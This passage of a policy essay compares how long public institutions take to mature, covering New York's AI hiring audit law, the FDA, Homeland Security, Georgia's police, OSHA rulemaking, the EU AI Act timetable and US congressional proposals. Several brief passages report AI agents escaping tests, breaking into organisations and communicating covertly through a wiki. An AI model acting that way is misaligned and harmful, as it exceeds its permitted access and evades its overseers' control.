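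For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers in autumn 2023 and searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They and their supervising researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 (about 5 percent) had published an audit.

The researchers found no audit for 95 percent of employers, but they explain that nobody can know how many of these employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. It covers a tool only if the tool's output is the sole factor, counts for more than any other factor or overrules other judgements, so two employers could buy the same software and only one might need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and the law provides no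 formal way to challenge their decision. When the researchers asked employers to correct the record, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

The published audits were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, and possibly most, would fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit but not published it. Withholding an audit may be rational for an employer, since a poor result could help someone sue for discrimination and the city was unlikely to notice a missing report.

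By early November 2024, more than a year later, Gerchick and colleagues could find only 44 reports, covering 116 audits (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department that enforces the law had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also tested the city's hotline by calling about hiring software, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department.

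Those 17 problems reflect the comptroller's judgment rather than a court's. But the gap is large, and the department could probably have avoided some of it easily. It had an enforcement workbook but didn't use it, and it didn't consult the city's technology office. That office might not have helped much, because its own process for assessing AI risks was still in development in April 2026, according to Smart Cities Dive.

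New York's law had most of the outward parts of regulation, including a definition, a duty, penalties and a department in charge. Overload doesn't seem to explain the result, since *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints by the time it was published. Mimicry fits better, because the city could claim a world first as soon as the law took effect, and the comptroller's check on enforcement came more than two years later. But the law was also poorly designed. It gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, according to *Null Compliance*, so even a very capable team would have struggled to catch employers that published nothing.

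### Two objections

One objection is that critics can wait to see whether a copied institution works, then call it mimicry if it fails and learning if it succeeds. Used this way, the theory fits every outcome, so it can't explain why some copied institutions fail.

The theory predicts that an agency with no rivals, whose funders don't measure results, will change its appearance more than its performance. This prediction could be wrong, so it can be tested against cases. India greatly expanded its spending on schools, teachers and training from 2001. In the rural areas that researchers had surveyed in 1996, 48 percent of teachers had been absent. When the researchers returned in 2008, preliminary results showed the same rate, although enrolment had risen and many schools had better buildings, as the theory predicts. The test works only if someone chooses the measure of performance before seeing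 the results, which critics of failed reforms may not do.

Another objection is that institutions often begin as copies and come to work later. When Meiji Japan set out to modernise after 1868, it borrowed much of its new state from Europe and modelled its postal service on Britain's. Japan later returned all ten letters in the letter experiment. Japanese officials might have taken a long time to develop their own way of running a post office.

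Andrews and colleagues accept that copying can work. In earlier papers, they concede that countries should simply adopt a cheap vaccine and that all good post offices may look much the same because the task demands it. But they argue that people have to adapt a copied institution through practice until it suits them. Japan's history fits this argument, since its reformers chose different foreign models for different purposes and adapted them. It also counts against the idea that copying is usually a mistake. The more useful question is what happens in the years after a government copies an institution.

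New York's experience partly supports those who defend formal institutions. Because the law gave the department a duty to enforce it, the comptroller could audit that enforcement and measure how poor it was. The department then agreed to carry out most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the software.

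One AI institute can probably borrow test software and safety methods from another. Judging a company's explanation, or ordering it to change a model it has just spent heavily on, depends more on skills that staff learn through practice.

### Telling form from function in an AI regulator

Many governments now have some of the forms of AI oversight. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on what they found. Outside the EU, none of them legally required developers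 to have their models evaluated.

A government may sensibly start by observing, so this is not proof of mimicry. Having binding rules doesn't prove that regulation works, either. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) gives the example of the Basel II banking rules, which required large international banks to disclose their internal risk models even though regulators mostly lacked the technical ability to judge them. The consequences became clear in the 2008 financial crisis.

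The failures in banking, New York and the aid projects suggest six questions to ask about an AI regulator:

| Question | A sign of form | A sign of function |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which companies and models the rules cover? | Companies decide for themselves | The regulator keeps its own list and can challenge a company's view |
| How do staff learn of trouble? | From complaints and the news | From compulsory reports and their own inspections |
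| Can staff judge what companies send them? | They confirm that the documents have arrived | They repeat some of the tests and find errors |
| What follows a bad finding? | A report | An official with the power to act, and a company that changes its model |
| How do politicians measure success? | By staff, meetings and documents | By outside checks on a sample of the regulator's decisions |
| How does the workload grow? | With every new law | As staff show that they can handle simpler cases |

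UK AISI's staff have shown good judgement by finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but developers decide what to do about them. The EU AI Office has the powers that UK AISI lacks, but its first requests for information don't show whether its staff can assess the answers. Better evidence would be a case in which the staff caught something a developer had left out or got wrong.

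A regulator doesn't need a long record to answer most of these questions, because an outsider can learn a good deal from one real case. Outsiders don't always need special access, either. For example, the 32 audits in which New York's department found a single problem were public, so anyone could have checked them.

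## How long public institutions have taken to work well

Few people have tried to measure how long a public institution that looks right takes to work well. Most of them studied whole countries, and their estimates range from about a decade to never. Single agencies have sometimes improved much faster. Their histories are a better guide to what an AI regulator could manage, but the agencies people write about tend to be unusual.

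### Whole states

According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2011* (2011), building institutions that can prevent repeated violence takes a generation. Even the fastest countries needed 15 to 30 years to get from the standard of a fragile state such as Haiti, whose government struggles to perform its basic functions, to that of a working one such as Ghana. The report's main evidence is a set of estimates of how long a typical fragile state would need to reach a modest threshold on six measures:

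| Measure | Years at the pace of the 20 fastest countries | Years at the pace of the fastest country to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic quality | 20 | 12 |
| Corruption | 27 | 14 |
| Military in politics | 17 | 10 |
| Government effectiveness | 36 | 13 |
| Control of corruption | 27 | 16 |
| Rule of law | 41 | 17 |

These figures are estimates of how long a typical fragile state would take to reach a threshold at an assumed speed, although the World Bank presented them as the time that the fastest reformers took. Pritchett and de Weijer (2010) calculated them in *Fragile States* from international ratings of governments. The ratings for bureaucratic quality, for example, run from 0 to 4. Fragile states averaged 1, and Pritchett and de Weijer set the threshold at 2.5, roughly the level of Kenya or Malawi. Guyana, the fastest country to pass it, had gained 0.125 points a year.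 At that speed, a typical fragile state would take 12 years to gain the 1.5 points it needed.

Guyana itself took about twice that long to rise from 0 to 3. The ratings for the last three measures in the table covered only 12 years, from 1996 to 2008. The figures for those measures, including the 41 and 17 years for establishing the rule of law, therefore extend a short trend in a straight line and are not observed durations.

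Pritchett and de Weijer wanted to persuade donors that a plan to fix a state in three to five years was wishful thinking. Their table is good enough for that, but they didn't offer it as a forecast. They wrote that counting on the pace of the single fastest country is like hoping that your child will be the most intelligent ever. At the average pace of developing countries that weren't fragile, a fragile state would need 116 years to reach the threshold for bureaucratic quality. At the recent pace of fragile states, it would never reach the threshold, because those states were getting worse.

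The destination is modest too. In the postal experiment, none of the ten letters sent to Ghana came back within three months.

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2016), in *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation*, applied a stricter standard to a larger group, 102 developing countries. They averaged three sets of ratings, covering areas such as corruption, the rule of law and public services, and rescaled them so that 0 was the worst score on record, usually Somalia's, and 10 the best, usually Singapore's. A typical rich country scores about 8. They counted a state as strong if it scored above 6.5, a little better than Uruguay.

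Only eight of the 102 countries passed. Four of them (Bahrain, Brunei, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) are small oil states, and the Bahamas and Singapore are also small. Chile and South Korea are the only larger countries of the eight. Together the eight have fewer than 100 million people, out of about 5.8 billion in all 102 countries.

Andrews and colleagues estimated how long the rest would need to reach 6.5 by dividing each country's remaining distance by its average yearly gain since 1996. Bangladesh was at 3.26 and gaining 0.013 points a year, so it would need more than 240 years. Croatia would need one year, Indonesia 68 and Ghana more than 4,600. At their current rates, 70 of the 102 countries would never reach 6.5, because their scores had fallen. Even a country improving faster than 90 percent of the others would take 78 years to get from 4 to 6.5.

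### What the national figures can't tell

These ratings mostly record the opinions of experts and survey respondents. Pritchett and de Weijer admit that such opinions may partly reflect how closely a government resembles what the raters expect a government to look like. If so, a state that copies the expected forms would score higher without working any better, even though the ratings are meant to expose such mimicry.

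It is harder to measure how fast a state's strength grows than how strong it is. The three sets of ratings that Andrews and colleagues used agree closely on which states are strong, with correlations above 0.83. On growth, the two sets with long enough records have a correlation of only 0.55. Estimates of years to maturity depend on these less consistent growth figures.

The process also doesn't follow a straight line. China's and India's scores both fell between 1996 and 2012, while their economies grew enormously. Andrews and colleagues report the view that growth raised expectations and put the state under more strain. The raters may also have become stricter. Either way, the falling scores are weak evidence that China's government will become incapable.

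The largest problem with applying these national figures to AI regulation is that Britain, the United States and most EU countries start near the top of the scale. Their courts enforce judgements and their tax offices collect taxes, so they don't have to build these institutions before they can supervise an AI company. The figures are more relevant to poorer countries that may soon copy the EU's AI Act. For rich countries, the better measure is how long one new agency takes to learn its job inside a state that already works.

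### The US Food and Drug Administration

In 1906 the US Congress banned interstate trade in adulterated or mislabelled food and drugs. It gave enforcement to the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, which later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The bureau's chemists had already been studying adulterated food since the 1880s. In 1908 the bureau won a case against the seller of a headache remedy called Cuforhedake Brane-Fude, whom a court fined $700.

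Gaps in the law then limited what the chemists could achieve. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a sham cancer cure, that the act covered false claims about what a medicine contained but not about what it could cure. Congress extended the act to false claims about cures in 1912, but only where the government could prove that the seller intended to defraud, so it still didn't cover sellers who sincerely believed in a useless product.

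In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing its safety, which no law required. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the stock only because the company had mislabeled it as an elixir, a word that implied it contained alcohol. The next year Congress required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

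In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer who had just joined the FDA, used this limited power to hold up a company's application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. The company complained to her superiors, who backed her. By the time it gave up, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the FDA's approval before selling it.

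The FDA gained the power to demand proof that drugs work in 1962, 56 years after the Pure Food and Drug Act. Much of that time was spent waiting for Congress, which made its two big changes only after disasters. At least by 1960, the agency's expertise exceeded its legal powers. The EU AI Office is in the opposite position. The EU gave it strong powers over AI models before any such disaster, and it is still hiring the people to use them.

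The more useful comparison may be the period after 1962, when the FDA, already an experienced agency, had to learn to use a new power to require evidence that drugs worked. Since 1938 it had let thousands of drugs onto the market on evidence of safety alone. In 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, to help judge whether those drugs worked. Upjohn went to court to keep selling one of them, a profitable combination of antibiotics called Panalba, and lost in 1970. By 1984 the FDA had dealt with nearly all of the more than 3,000 products under review and found about a thousand of them ineffective.

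The FDA had been regulating drugs for half a century, but it still needed eight years to win a hard fight under the new law and 22 to clear most of the backlog. An AI regulator would have the advantage that much of its backlog would disappear without any work, because few people still use an AI model five years after its release. But the FDA had advantages too, since a drug doesn't change while officials study it, and chemists in the 1960s didn't have to replace their methods every few months.

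### The US Department of Homeland Security

A government can also try to build a capable agency quickly by merging existing ones. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, which began operations in 2003. The department could use its powers at once because bodies such as the Coast Guard brought their staff, ships and working practices with them.

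The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, keeps a list of government operations that are at high risk of waste, fraud or mismanagement, or that need major change. GAO added the creation of the Department of Homeland Security to the list in January 2003 because the department had to merge 22 agencies, several of them already badly run, into one (Currie 2025, *Department of Homeland Security*). In 2023, after 20 years, GAO decided that the department had improved enough to narrow the entry to information technology and finance, and the narrower entry is still on the list.

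GAO's *Financial Management Systems* (2026) shows why finance took so long. The department tried and failed to build a single accounting system between 2004 and 2006, and again between 2007 and 2011. In 2014 it let its parts modernise separately. The Coast Guard switched to its new system in December 2021, but the department didn't declare it fully operational until August 2025, and then only "with limitations". Officials now plan again to move every part of the department into one system.

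By March 2026 the department had met two of the eight financial goals it agreed with GAO. It got its first clean audit, an opinion that its accounts were reliable, for the 2013 financial year, and has had one every year since. But its auditors have never given a clean opinion on its internal controls, the routine checks that stop errors and fraud. The department doesn't expect one before the audit for 2027. It met two of the three legal requirements for federal financial systems in 2021, but none from 2022 to 2024.

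Accounting is only part of the job, and a department with poor bookkeeping can still guard a coast. The Department of Homeland Security also doesn't seem unusually resistant to advice. According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), it has carried out 86 percent of the recommendations GAO made to it five years earlier, compared with 77 percent across the government. It is also far larger than the AI bodies, with a yearly budget of about $60 billion, while they have tens or hundreds of staff.

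The history of merged agencies is most relevant to countries such as Britain, where many regulators share power over AI. A government that merged their AI teams would have experienced people on the first day, but would probably need years to combine their computers, contracts and procedures. A small new body would avoid most of that work but start without the experience. Governments have sometimes found experienced staff quickly, as they did for new bank supervisory agencies and when the FDA hired drug reviewers in the 1990s.

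### Georgia's police

The quickest success among these cases was in Georgia, which observers had often called a failed state. Before the Rose Revolution of 2003, recruits paid about $2,000 in bribes to join the police, for a starting salary of around $20 a month, and earned the money back by taking bribes themselves. Drivers could hardly go ten kilometres without a traffic officer stopping them for a couple of dollars (Osmanov 2020, *Police Reform in Georgia*).

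Georgia's new government under President Mikheil Saakashvili concluded that it couldn't repair the police gradually, because honest recruits would soon learn corruption from their colleagues. According to *Fighting Corruption in Public Services*, a World Bank book, officials debated whether to dismiss all 16,000 traffic police overnight. Some worried about road safety until the new force was ready, but the reformers replied that the old force had never done anything for road safety.

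In 2004 Georgia's government dismissed about 15,000 police officers, roughly half the national total, and kept only 15 percent of the traffic police. For about a month the country had almost no traffic police. The government hired young replacements through open examinations and raised police pay nine- or tenfold. To test officers, agents with hidden cameras broke traffic rules in front of them and offered a bribe if stopped. Officers who ignored the offence lost their jobs, those who took the money went to prison, and those who refused it could expect a bonus or a recommendation for promotion.

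By 2006, 75 percent of Georgians rated the police favourably for their readiness to help and ability to fight crime. In a later survey of police corruption in 86 countries, only Finland did better than Georgia, according to *Fighting Corruption in Public Services*. The government thus took about two years to bring everyday policing from set-up to something close to maturity.

Georgia's government took some short cuts in reforming its police. Stanford CDDRL's *Police Reform in Georgia* notes that the money for the new salaries came from foreign donors, from business owners whose funds the government requisitioned, and from other questionable sources. The government also began with the traffic police. Shota Utiashvili, an official at the time, later explained that it picked them "exactly because it was easiest", since they dealt with drivers rather than dangerous criminals. Their work also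 needed little specialist skill. In the criminal police, where experience mattered more, a third of the old officers stayed.

The reformed force never became independent of the government in power. Saakashvili's government used it to break up protests in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and to intimidate opponents. The party that replaced him in 2012 promised to keep politics out of the police but then used them against members of the previous government. Trust in the police fell from 67 percent in 2011 to 47 percent in 2019, according to Osmanov, and was 55 percent in CRRC's *Caucasus Barometer 2024 regional dataset (Armenia and Georgia)*. In 2025, staff of Georgia's ombudsman visited 573 people during protests, and 302 of them alleged mistreatment, according to InterPressNews' *Ombudsman's 2025 report*.

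The police had stopped taking bribes from drivers but still obeyed ministers. Reform from the top could end petty bribery quickly because the president wanted that, but he had much less reason to create a force that could refuse his orders. An AI regulator that depends on a minister's enthusiasm could likewise become quick and competent in most of its work but fail to reach conclusions the minister dislikes.

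### Good agencies in weak states

Development scholars use the term "pockets of effectiveness" for public agencies that work well in countries where most others don't. India scores only 4.6 on Andrews and colleagues' ten-point scale, yet it put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2014, and its election commission runs free and fair elections for the largest electorate in the world. Indian officials do much worse at running schools and clinics, collecting taxes and enforcing regulations.

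Nigeria's food and drug regulator shows that an agency can become effective years after it is founded, even when the rest of the state has changed little. It opened in 1993 but had little effect on a market full of fake medicines until 2001, when a pharmacist named Dora Akunyili took charge. She replaced corrupt staff, stopped imports from suspect manufacturers and had counterfeit drugs burned in public. The agency's reputation rose within a few years.

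Accounts of these agencies tend to mention the same few advantages, such as a narrow task with visible results, a capable leader who can choose staff, and a powerful politician who shields the agency. An agency can have these advantages before the whole civil service improves, so it doesn't necessarily need the decades shown in the national figures. This is why Georgia could clean up its traffic police in two years while its courts and ministries lagged behind.

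A capable state can also have weak agencies. The United States is rich and has strong institutions, but New York City enforced its law on hiring software badly. A capable state gives a new agency honest courts, a reliable payroll and educated recruits, but the staff still have to learn about AI.

India's record also suggests which parts of AI oversight could mature first. Reaching Mars took a fairly small group of experts who could work largely undisturbed, and no company stood to gain from their failure. Testing AI models is similar, which may be why UK AISI found vulnerabilities in unreleased models so soon after it was founded. Enforcing duties against an unwilling company is more like collecting taxes, because officials need to withstand lawyers, lobbying and job offers as well as be right. The EU AI Office has only started on enforcement, and there are fewer examples of agencies that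 learned to do it quickly.

Pockets can also fade, as several African tax authorities did after impressive starts.

### The cases nobody writes about

All of these timings suffer from selection bias, because the cases people study differ systematically from those they ignore. For example, nobody could have predicted which 20 countries in the World Bank's table would be fastest, and a government that begins a reform today can't choose to be one of the fastest.

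Success stories about single agencies are also a biased sample. Georgia's police reform became famous because it worked. Ukraine brought in some of the same Georgian officials and launched its own patrol police in 2015. The new officers were popular at first, but the government dismissed fewer than one in ten of the older police it vetted, and courts reinstated many of those it dismissed. Researchers who looked only at Georgia would conclude that two years is enough, but Georgia is a single case, in which the president had just won 97 percent of the vote.

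Leaving out unfinished cases distorts the averages further. Suppose a government sets up five agencies, and two of them work well after five and seven years while the other three never do. The successes took six years on average, but someone who plans a sixth agency around that figure misses the most important fact, that the agency will probably fail. The strongest reason to take the work of Andrews and colleagues seriously, despite its weak measurements, is that they counted the countries that made no progress.

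The bias can also be towards pessimism. Andrews and colleagues kept countries such as South Korea in their sample because excluding them for now being rich would hide the successes. However, the United Nations list they used classes Poland, Hungary, Slovenia and Slovakia as developed, which removed four countries that rebuilt much of their government after 1989. Pritchett and de Weijer acknowledge a similar bias with fragile states, which are listed as fragile partly because they have recently declined. Homeland Security is easy to study because GAO follows troubled agencies for decades and pays less attention to those that run smoothly.

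Dating the milestones takes judgement. In the table below, set-up is the year the agency or power began, and the other columns count the years from then. Most rows give more than one figure for maturity because it depends heavily on the standard chosen. The EU AI Office took about two and a half years to go from set-up to first use, partly because its powers hadn't yet taken effect. That is slower than most of the cases in the table, but still a small part of the time institutions have usually taken to mature.

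| Case | Set-up | Years to first use | Years to maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug regulation | 1906 | 2 | 54 to Kelsey's stand on thalidomide |
| The FDA's power to require proof that drugs work | 1962 | 4, when it began reviewing older drugs | 8 to victory over Upjohn; 22 to clear most of the backlog |
| US Department of Homeland Security | 2003 | 0, through the agencies it absorbed | 10 to a clean audit of its accounts; at least 24 to sound internal controls |
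| Georgia's patrol police | 2004 | Less than 1 | About 2 for everyday policing; not yet independent of politicians after more than 20 |
| Bureaucracy of a typical fragile state (calculated) | Not applicable | Not applicable | 12 at the fastest country's pace; 20 at that of the fastest 20; 116 at the average pace of other developing countries |

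## Passing laws and writing rules

The EU AI Office spent most of its first two and a half years waiting for its powers to take effect. Other regulators wait too, because rules usually come in stages. A legislature passes a statute with general duties, and then an agency or standards body writes the detailed requirements for companies. Courts can strike down those requirements and legislators can postpone them, so years may pass between the first proposal and the day anyone can penalize a company.

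### How long American rules take

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) timed all 58 significant standards that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took 93 months on average, or nearly eight years. It took about 54 of those months to publish a proposal and another 39 to issue the final rule. The fastest standard took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolding, took 19 years. The average leaves out standards OSHA had not finished, such as a silica standard that its staff began in 1997 and were still working on in 2012.

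Collecting evidence takes most of the time. The Supreme Court requires OSHA to show that employers have the technology to meet a standard and can afford to, and courts want this shown industry by industry. OSHA's staff therefore visit workplaces to see how employers use a chemical or machine, but generally only with the employer's permission. If they want to send out a survey instead, designing it and getting White House approval takes at least a year. Consulting small businesses through a formal panel adds about eight months. Public comments and hearings follow, and then opponents can sue.

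OSHA was much faster when it was new. According to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, it took between six months and two years to write major rules, including controversial ones on asbestos. Congress, presidents and courts added most of the extra steps from 1980 onwards. OSHA is also slow by American standards, taking 50 percent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. But an AI agency would also have to prove to a court how a rule would affect many kinds of business.

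Two of the 58 standards failed completely, and OSHA had moved both from proposal to final rule in about a year or less. The first set exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once. It took 15 months in total, less than any other standard, but a court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA hadn't shown that each substance posed a significant risk. The second covered injuries from repetitive or awkward work. OSHA put nearly 50 full-time staff on it, instead of the usual five or so, and Congress cancelled it soon afterwards. Speed alone probably didn't cause these failures, since OSHA finished some narrow standards in under two years without such trouble. Both failed rules were broad and expensive and had powerful opponents, and the same might well be true of a general rule on AI.

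Deadlines speed up rulemaking to some extent. OSHA took 55 months on average to issue the nine standards for which Congress or a court had set a timetable, about half as long as it took for the others. At least three of the nine were also exempt from some of the usual steps, so the deadlines don't explain the whole difference.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the financial crisis, gave financial regulators far more deadlines and required them to write roughly 400 rules. The law firm Davis Polk found that after three years they had missed about 60 percent of the deadlines that had passed and had finished only about 40 percent of the rules. In 2011 a federal appeals court threw out a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule for poor economic analysis, which gave financial regulators a reason to work more slowly.

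The SEC wrote one Dodd-Frank rule three times. The rule, due in April 2011, required oil, gas and mining companies to disclose their payments to governments. The SEC issued the first version in 2012, and a court threw it out in 2013. Congress cancelled the second version in 2017, and the SEC issued a third in December 2020. A deadline can make a rule a priority, but an agency with hundreds of deadlines can't prioritize every rule.

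### The EU AI Act's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and national governments then took more than three years to agree on the text. ChatGPT came out in the middle of this, and they added rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal hadn't covered. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start in phases:

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal | Original date |
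|---|---|---|---|
| Act in force | August 2024 | 39 | |
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 | 45 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 51 | Unchanged |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 79 | August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 87 | August 2027 |

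Developers that released a general-purpose model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply with the Act, according to the law firm WSGR.

High-risk systems include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and AI that acts as a safety part in a product such as a medical device. The Act requires them to have, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Under EU product law, private standards bodies do most of the work of defining what that means. If a company follows their harmonised standards, regulators presume that it complies with the law.

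The Commission had asked the standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed that date. The Commission also missed its own February 2026 deadline under the Act for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. These were still a draft when it announced the start of enforcement at the end of July (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). According to a European Parliament briefing that Gao cites, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for supervising AI by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025. Some of the others may have had a working authority and not reported it, but the low number is still a poor sign.

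Each of these delays made the others worse. Companies had no standards to follow, and independent certifiers had none to certify against. National authorities couldn't approve the certifiers until governments had set up those authorities. The legislators had fixed the date the duties would begin, but left the content of those duties to organisations that neither they nor the Commission controlled.

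In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties until the standards and certifiers were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest, as Christoph explains. The final law, known as the AI Omnibus, set new fixed dates instead. A conditional start ensures that companies have standards to follow, but it also rewards anyone who wants those standards to be late. Fixed dates tell companies when to be ready, but in 2027 the duties could again be due before the standards and certifiers are ready. In November 2026 the Commission was still collecting comments on a template that some users of high-risk systems will need, as Uuk reports.

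Politics probably contributed to the delay too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies called for a two-year pause. But the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule despite similar pressure. The AI Office organised the drafting of the code of practice that explains those rules. The code came out in July 2025, two months late but just before the rules took effect. The office had only a few dozen developers to deal with and didn't have to wait for 27 governments or an outside standards body. The number of organisations that have to finish their part seems to be a good guide to how late a law will be.

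The AI Omnibus took about eight months. It also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, starting in December 2026. The EU can legislate quickly when a change is narrow and the harm is familiar, or when a deadline is about to pass.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In late August the AI Office sent its first formal questions to more than 30 developers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one set covered safety and security and the other copyright and transparency. Most went to companies that weren't yet in informal contact with the office, which prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". The companies can't ignore the questions, because the Commission can fine them for false or incomplete answers as well as for breaking the rules.

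In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. This is progress, because the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Commission's spokesman wouldn't say when the report arrived. He also warned that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

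Bloomberg has reported that the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). These would concern the Hugging Face break-in and a similar case in which Anthropic's model attacked three organisations during a test. The Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies. If it opens the investigations then, it will have moved about as fast as it did against X under the Digital Services Act.

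The Commission might lose because the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened while the developers were testing their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that legal experts therefore doubted the law covers models that escape from a test. The Commission could reasonably argue that the developers should have assessed the risk during their internal research, but no court has considered that argument. The legislators who settled the text in 2023 probably assumed that harm starts after release. If the Commission loses, it will need another amendment, and even the AI Omnibus took eight months.

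### Waiting for Congress

The US Congress has not yet given any federal body power to regulate frontier developers. The most ambitious recent attempt is the draft Great American AI Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would give CAISI, the American testing centre since renamed CAISSI, a legal basis and more money, and have it license private auditors. It would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats thought this part too broad, which left the draft almost no chance of passing in 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

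Obernolte then tried to pass it in pieces. In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the testing centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026. He proposed an amendment for $100 million a year but withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Most of the accompanying bills covered research, training and voluntary guidelines.

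In September the Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a much stricter bill. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). By then the heads of several AI companies were themselves calling for regulation. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that a group of House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess of nearly two months until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

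Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. President Trump can still veto bills, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, which Democrats don't have. The bill to write the testing centre into law seems the most likely to pass because both parties have already voted for it. A regulator like the one Schatz and Warner propose would need Republican votes or a change of mind by Trump.

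Suppose Congress passed such a law in mid-2027 and told the new body to write rules. If the body worked as fast as OSHA did on its fastest standard, the first rule would arrive in autumn 2028. At OSHA's average speed, the rule would arrive in 2035.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, told Transformer that change often comes slowly, interrupted by short spurts of legislation, a pattern he called "punctuated equilibria", after a theory of evolution. AI capabilities might grow for a while without any response from Congress, until an accident frightens or hurts people and Congress suddenly wants to strengthen the testing centre.

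American drug law, which Congress twice strengthened after disasters, fits this account. The 1938 law also shows why work done in quiet years matters. Congress had been debating a draft since 1933, so it had a text ready when the elixir poisonings happened in 1937. Without that draft, lawmakers would have had to write one while the public was demanding action. Work on the testing centre's bill may prove useful in the same way, even if this Congress never passes it.

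Bullock doesn't say how bad an accident has to be to set off a burst. In 2026 AI agents broke into several companies and Congress still did nothing, so a burst might need deaths or large losses. Bullock's account also fits Congress better than the states. California and New York already require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). These laws fill part of the gap, but they also make a federal law harder to pass, because the industry's main request is that Congress override them.

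### Shorter paths and their weaknesses

Legislators can save years by writing a broad duty that an agency can enforce without first writing detailed rules. American employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them. OSHA used it against Walmart after about 2,000 shoppers trampled a worker to death in 2008, although it had no standard on crowds. But OSHA has to prove that the industry already recognised the hazard, so the duty is weakest against new dangers, which worry AI regulators most. Broad wording also invites lawsuits, particularly since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what unclear statutes mean.

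Another shortcut is to adopt standards that industry has already written. Congress let OSHA do this in its first two years without the usual hearings and comments, and the agency adopted about 200 sets of voluntary industry standards almost at once. Most of them have never changed, because updating one requires the full procedure. AI safety practices adopted in 2027 and left unchanged would become outdated much faster than rules for ladders.

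#### Codes of practice

The EU avoided some of this with its code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted in less than a year with advice from companies, researchers and campaigners. A code is easier to revise than a law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU code. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other developers more requests for information.

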